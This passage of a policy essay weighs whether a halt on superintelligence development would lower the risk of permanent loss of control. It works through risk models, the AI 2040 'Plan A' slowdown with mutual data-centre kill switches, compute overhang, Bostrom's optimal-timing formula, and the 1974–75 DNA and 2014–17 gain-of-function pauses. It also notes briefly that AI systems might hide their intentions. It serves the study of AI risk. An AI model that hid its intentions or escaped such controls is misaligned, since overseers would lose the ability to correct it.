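10(1 − *p*) − 10*p* − 1 = 9 − 20*p*.

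Grace sets *p*, the chance of disaster, at 50%. The expected payoff from building alone is then −1, so neither player gains by building while the other holds back. If *p* is 20%, the payoff is +5, and building is the better choice whatever the other player does. But Grace says these payoffs are made up, and human extinction is surely worse than losing ten times the cost of a research project. If a disaster meant losing 100 units, building alone would be worthwhile only when *p* was below about 8%.

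The game also implies that a halt could become less stable as researchers make the system safer, because being the first to build it becomes more attractive. A country that broke the halt then would at least be taking a smaller risk with everyone's lives.

### A worked example

Some illustrative numbers show when a halt helps. Say that building a superintelligence today would carry a 20% risk of permanent loss of control. Preparation, meaning safety research, better tests and better rules, lowers the risk continuously at a rate of 10% a year. After *t* years the risk is

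20% × e^(−0.1*t*).

If a five-year halt holds and somebody then builds the system, the risk is

20% × e^(−0.5) = 20% × 0.607 ≈ 12.1%.

Now suppose the halt may break down, also at a rate of 10% a year, and that whoever breaks it builds the system immediately. The chance that the halt survives all five years is e^(−0.5), or 60.7%, which leaves a 39.3% chance that somebody builds early. If the evaders are as well prepared as everyone else at that moment, the total risk is

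∫₀⁵ 0.1e^(−0.1*t*) × 0.2e^(−0.1*t*) d*t* + e^(−0.5) × 0.2e^(−0.5).

The integral, which covers the cases in which the halt breaks down, contributes 6.3%, and the other term, which covers the case in which it holds, contributes 7.4%. The total is 13.7%, so an unreliable halt is nearly as good as a perfect one.

But evaders may be much more reckless. A secret project has few outside experts to consult and good reason to hurry. If evaders always carry a 40% risk, the total is

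39.3% × 40% + 60.7% × 12.1% = 15.7% + 7.4% = 23.1%.

That is worse than no halt. At this breakdown rate, the halt does harm whenever the evaders' risk is above about 32%. If their risk is 40%, the halt does harm unless the breakdown rate is below about 6.6% a year.

Finally, suppose the halt holds perfectly but preparation achieves nothing. The risk when the halt ends is still 20%, but everyone has had five more years before facing it.

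| Five-year halt | Risk of permanent loss of control |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| Holds, and preparation works | 12.1% |
| May break down, with well-prepared evaders | 13.7% |
| May break down, with evaders at 40% | 23.1% |
| Holds, but preparation achieves nothing | 20%, five years later |

In the last row, the view that a halt is safety while it lasts seems right but incomplete. Five years of life are worth having, as they are for a patient whose doctors can only postpone a fatal illness. But the delay makes the patient no less ill, and a government would be wrong to claim that the halt had reduced the danger.

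The strictest view is harder to defend when applied to the 12.1% in the table. A one-in-eight chance of losing control forever is not safe by any ordinary standard, but if the catastrophe killed all eight billion people, reducing the risk from 20% to 12.1% would mean about 630 million fewer expected deaths. A definition of safety that ignores that reduction is a poor guide to policy. The best of the three tests seems to be whether a halt lowers the eventual risk, as long as that includes the risk from people who break the halt.

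The rate of preparation also matters more than the length of the halt. If researchers worked twice as effectively, so that the risk fell at 20% a year, a halt of two and a half years would bring it to the same 12.1% and have less time to break down. Even with evaders at 40%, the total risk would be 18.3%, which is lower than with no halt.

### Plan A

*AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, is the most detailed recent proposal for a slowdown. In the scenario, called Plan A, the United States and China agree to slow down together, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, told Axios that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

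Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the July attack on Hugging Face, is another of the six authors named in a discussion of *AI 2040*. His earlier essay, *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), ranks responses to the danger by how much political will they need, from a strong international agreement down to the efforts of a few worried employees at a company that mostly ignores the problem.

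*AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes Plan A, under which each country regulates its own companies and lets the other countries check what those companies do. About 99% of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres that governments could declare to one another. The plan's authors think something like it has a 5–20% chance of happening. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if it does. He compares that to playing Russian roulette with everyone, but thinks every alternative is worse.

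The 15% is a personal judgement that nobody can check, but it shows that even the people who designed a ten-year slowdown do not expect it to make superintelligence safe by the strictest standard. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* makes the same point as the worked example, that the effort put into safety matters more than the number of years. It also rates a breakdown of the deal as a bigger risk than secret projects.

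### Unused computing power

A halt can increase later risk even if everyone obeys it. Suppose the law stops companies from training more capable models, but chipmakers keep improving and selling chips. When the halt ends, developers can train much larger models than before. Researchers call this unused computing power an overhang. AI might then advance suddenly, leaving people little time to find the flaws in one generation of models before the next arrives.

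Nora Belrose (2023), in *AI pause will likely backfire*, estimated how large the jump after a halt could be. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power a given sum could buy doubled every two and a half years. At that rate, it would grow fourfold during a five-year halt, 16-fold in ten years and 256-fold in 20. Governments could lift the halt gradually, but Belrose doubts that politicians would keep to a careful schedule. She also expects existing models to become more capable during the halt, because cheaper chips would allow them to run for longer on each problem.

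In the worked example, a halt that holds cuts the risk from 20% to 12.1%. The jump when the halt ends would have to multiply the remaining risk by about 1.65 to cancel that benefit.

Plan A could build up a much larger overhang. It would stop software progress from about 2030 but let countries keep adding computing power, because large models that reason in readable text are probably easier to supervise. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* calculates that computing power would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Plan A estimates that every tenfold increase would make a runaway period of AI improving AI about five times faster. If the deal collapsed in 2033, that period would be about 25 times faster (5 × 5). A collapse in 2040 would make it about 600 times faster, so a process that might have taken a year could be over in a day.

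Unused algorithms would pile up as well. Companies would have to publish new methods, and an international body would decide which ones were too dangerous to use. A country that broke the deal could start using all the forbidden methods at once.

Plan A proposes that each side be able to destroy the other's computing power. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and their chips would stop working unless China sent regular messages. China would put its own data centres in Canada on similar terms. Forethought doubts that either side would carry out the threat. If the United States cheated, China could destroy the American data centres, but it would expect to lose its own in return, so it might prefer to join the race. China might also hesitate for a few days, which could be too long.

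Forethought leans towards having countries stop making new chips while letting software improve slowly. Software is more likely than chips to leak to secret projects, and the resulting systems might be harder to understand. But governments could add chips later if this approach went badly, while it would be very hard to persuade them to destroy chips they already had.

The overhang is therefore a good reason to include chips in a halt, but a weaker reason to oppose halts. MIRI's draft agreement, which controls chips and research, would leave less unused capacity than Plan A. A law that covered only training would be easier to pass, because chips have many other uses, but it would create the problem Belrose describes.

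How much the overhang matters also depends on how dangerous AI would be without a halt. Forethought points out that if ordinary progress carried a 99% risk of extinction, faster progress could hardly be worse. If the risk were 10%, and a shortage of computing power would have kept progress slow, a failed halt could do great harm.

### Can researchers prepare without newer models?

The worked example assumes that the risk falls during a halt. Belrose thinks a halt would slow safety research, because researchers learn by testing ideas on AI systems, seeing what goes wrong and trying again. She points to the years before 2020, when they had nothing like a general AI to study and spent much of their time on theory that proved of little use.

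She was writing in 2023 and pictured researchers stuck with GPT-4, which she considered already well aligned. A halt now would leave researchers with much more capable systems, which still have plenty of faults to study, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. They would probably run short of useful experiments eventually, but this seems very unlikely in the first year or two.

Belrose's argument works better as a reason to choose the timing of a halt carefully. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have built a system capable of becoming dangerous but before they deploy it widely, because they can then test the real system and use it to help with the research. He imagines very fast safety progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and slower progress after that. He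 summarises his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should build such a system quickly and then take their time before deploying it widely.

Yudkowsky would object that studying such a system may already be the first critical try. A late pause also requires a developer far enough ahead to stop. Bostrom finds the option of the leading company using up its lead on safety work relatively attractive, because it needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that current leads are a few months at most. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 each lasted less than three weeks.

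A longer pause would need governments, and Bostrom lists many ways they could mishandle it. They might act too early, so that people see no benefit and refuse to pause again when it matters. They might exempt military projects, which would move the work to places with less public oversight. Belrose worries that safety-minded researchers would obey while the least careful moved to countries without a halt, or worked for them remotely. Her concern corresponds to the 23.1% row of the table. It applies mostly to a halt by one or a few countries, which she regards as the only realistic kind.

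### People who die while waiting

Bostrom objects to a long halt mainly because ordinary life is also dangerous. About 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases of old age that a superintelligence might cure. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. The patient may sensibly wait for a better surgeon but could die in the meantime.

He assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average, and that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. People would then live about 1,400 years. If the only choice was between building it now and never building it, a risk of *x* would be worth taking for the sake of a longer expected life when

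(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any risk below about 97%.

Waiting is also an option, and Bostrom gives a formula for how long. Let *p* be the risk today, *r* the rate at which it falls, *m*₀ the yearly death rate now, and *m*₁ the death rate after success. The best time to wait is

(1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)].

In the worked example, *p* is 0.2 and *r* is 0.1, and Bostrom takes *m*₀ as 1/40 and *m*₁ as 1/1,400. The answer is about 0.3 years, or less than four months, so a five-year halt would be far too long even if it held perfectly.

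But this result depends heavily on the death rate. A rate of one in 40 means 2.5% of people die each year, or 200 million out of eight billion. In reality, about 170,000 people die each day, which is about 62 million a year, or less than 0.8%. Bostrom's formula treats everyone as equally likely to die in any year, whereas most people alive today are fairly young and will probably die decades from now. With the real death rate, the same formula gives a wait of about 11 years, or slightly less because the population is growing older. A successful five-year halt then looks too short.

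A rough count of lives also supports the halt. About 310 million people would die of ordinary causes during the five years, and a superintelligence could not have saved all of them. The halt would prevent about 630 million expected deaths.

Bostrom also works out versions in which people value the near future more than the distant one, or in which life becomes much better after success. Most of these versions still favour waits of a few years or less. The best length of wait varies from person to person, since somebody who is 85 or seriously ill has much more to lose from a delay than a healthy teenager. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off would favour moving faster.

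All these calculations count only people alive now. In an essay two decades earlier, Bostrom had considered everyone who might ever live, and concluded that delaying technology by more than 10 million years could be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point. When he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online, he stressed that it leaves out that perspective and does not settle the best timing all things considered. In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström still took it as an argument for rushing, a position he calls "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

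People can reject Bostrom's short waits and still take seriously the deaths he describes. If superintelligence would bring the cures he hopes for, a halt would mean that some people die who could have been saved. Those deaths are hardest to justify when nobody is using the time to reduce the risk.

### When a temporary halt becomes permanent

Some halts last much longer than intended. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (Barnett, 2023) gives the example of Germany, which suspended part of its nuclear programme for three months after the Fukushima accident in 2011. The suspension became part of a plan to close all the country's nuclear plants. Barnett estimated a 10% to 50% chance of laws that would delay advanced AI by more than ten years, with no fixed end date.

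He thinks AI is especially likely to go this way if developers must prove that a system is safe before they can resume, because nobody knows how to prove that an AI is not hiding its intentions. The overhang would add to the problem, because a longer halt would lead to a bigger jump at the end and make governments more nervous about ending it.

Someone who accepts only a lasting solution may want an indefinite halt. Barnett argues that keeping one in place for more than a few decades would probably require a worldwide police state, because training would eventually become cheap enough for almost anyone. That forecast is very uncertain, but it is a reason to write the conditions for ending a halt into the law that starts it.

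### The recombinant DNA halt of 1974–75

Biologists have stopped dangerous research before. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different species and put it into bacteria, which then copied it. Some worried that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and spread cancer.

In July 1974, Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten other scientists published a letter in which they asked colleagues everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria. The letter had no legal force, but as far as anyone knows, researchers around the world complied. The scientists also called for an international meeting early the next year, so there was a plan for ending the halt.

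About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to its estimated danger, but that researchers should still not attempt the most dangerous experiments. The precautions included sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these ideas into rules for the research it funded.

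During the seven-month halt, scientists agreed on how to work safely but gathered little new evidence about the danger. Most of the evidence came later, from experiments under the new rules. In the late 1970s, for instance, a team at the NIH put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and found that the DNA in this form infected mice far less easily than the virus itself did. The NIH then relaxed its rules in stages. By 1982 American patients could buy insulin made by altered bacteria.

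This temporary halt left the work safer than before, and it supports Belrose's view that researchers learn most once they can experiment again. The harm it prevented is harder to judge, because the danger turned out to be smaller than people had feared. Copying it for AI would also be difficult. In 1974 relatively few laboratories could do the experiments, most of them depended on public money, and no company stood to lose billions of dollars by waiting a few months.

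### The gain-of-function funding pause of 2014–17

The other halt concerned gain-of-function research, which gives a virus new abilities so that scientists can study how it might become more dangerous. In 2011 two teams altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. In 2014 US government laboratories had a series of accidents, including one that may have exposed dozens of workers to anthrax. These accidents made people doubt that even good laboratories could contain such viruses.

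In October 2014 the White House stopped new federal funding for research expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. It asked scientists already funded for such work to stop voluntarily. The pause affected 21 NIH projects, but NIH later let ten continue, partly because some were helping to develop treatments or track outbreaks. Laboratories that relied on private or foreign money could legally continue.

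The government used the pause to commission a roughly 1,000-page study of the risks and benefits. The frequency of laboratory accidents was hard to estimate because there were few good records. In 2016 a federal advisory board concluded that only a small part of gain-of-function research was dangerous enough to need extra review. The NIH ended the pause in December 2017, when the health department adopted a procedure for reviewing such projects before funding them.

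Under the new procedure, officials approved two bird flu projects without announcing it, and the public found out from journalists in 2019. Critics said that too few projects were sent for review and that the reviewers' reasoning was secret. In May 2025, more than ten years after the first pause, President Trump ordered a new suspension of federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until officials had written stricter rules.

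The funding pause lasted about five times as long as the halt on recombinant DNA but resolved less. The Asilomar conference produced specific precautions that laboratories could adopt, such as using a weakened strain of bacteria. The funding pause mostly produced a review process, which helps only if reviewers see the right projects and judge them well. An AI halt that ended with a new committee but no better way to control the systems would probably lower the risk about as little as the funding pause did.

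Neither case tests the danger of an overhang. A biologist who went back to work in 1975 could do roughly the same experiments as the year before, but an AI company that resumed after five years might be able to buy four times as much computing power for the same money.
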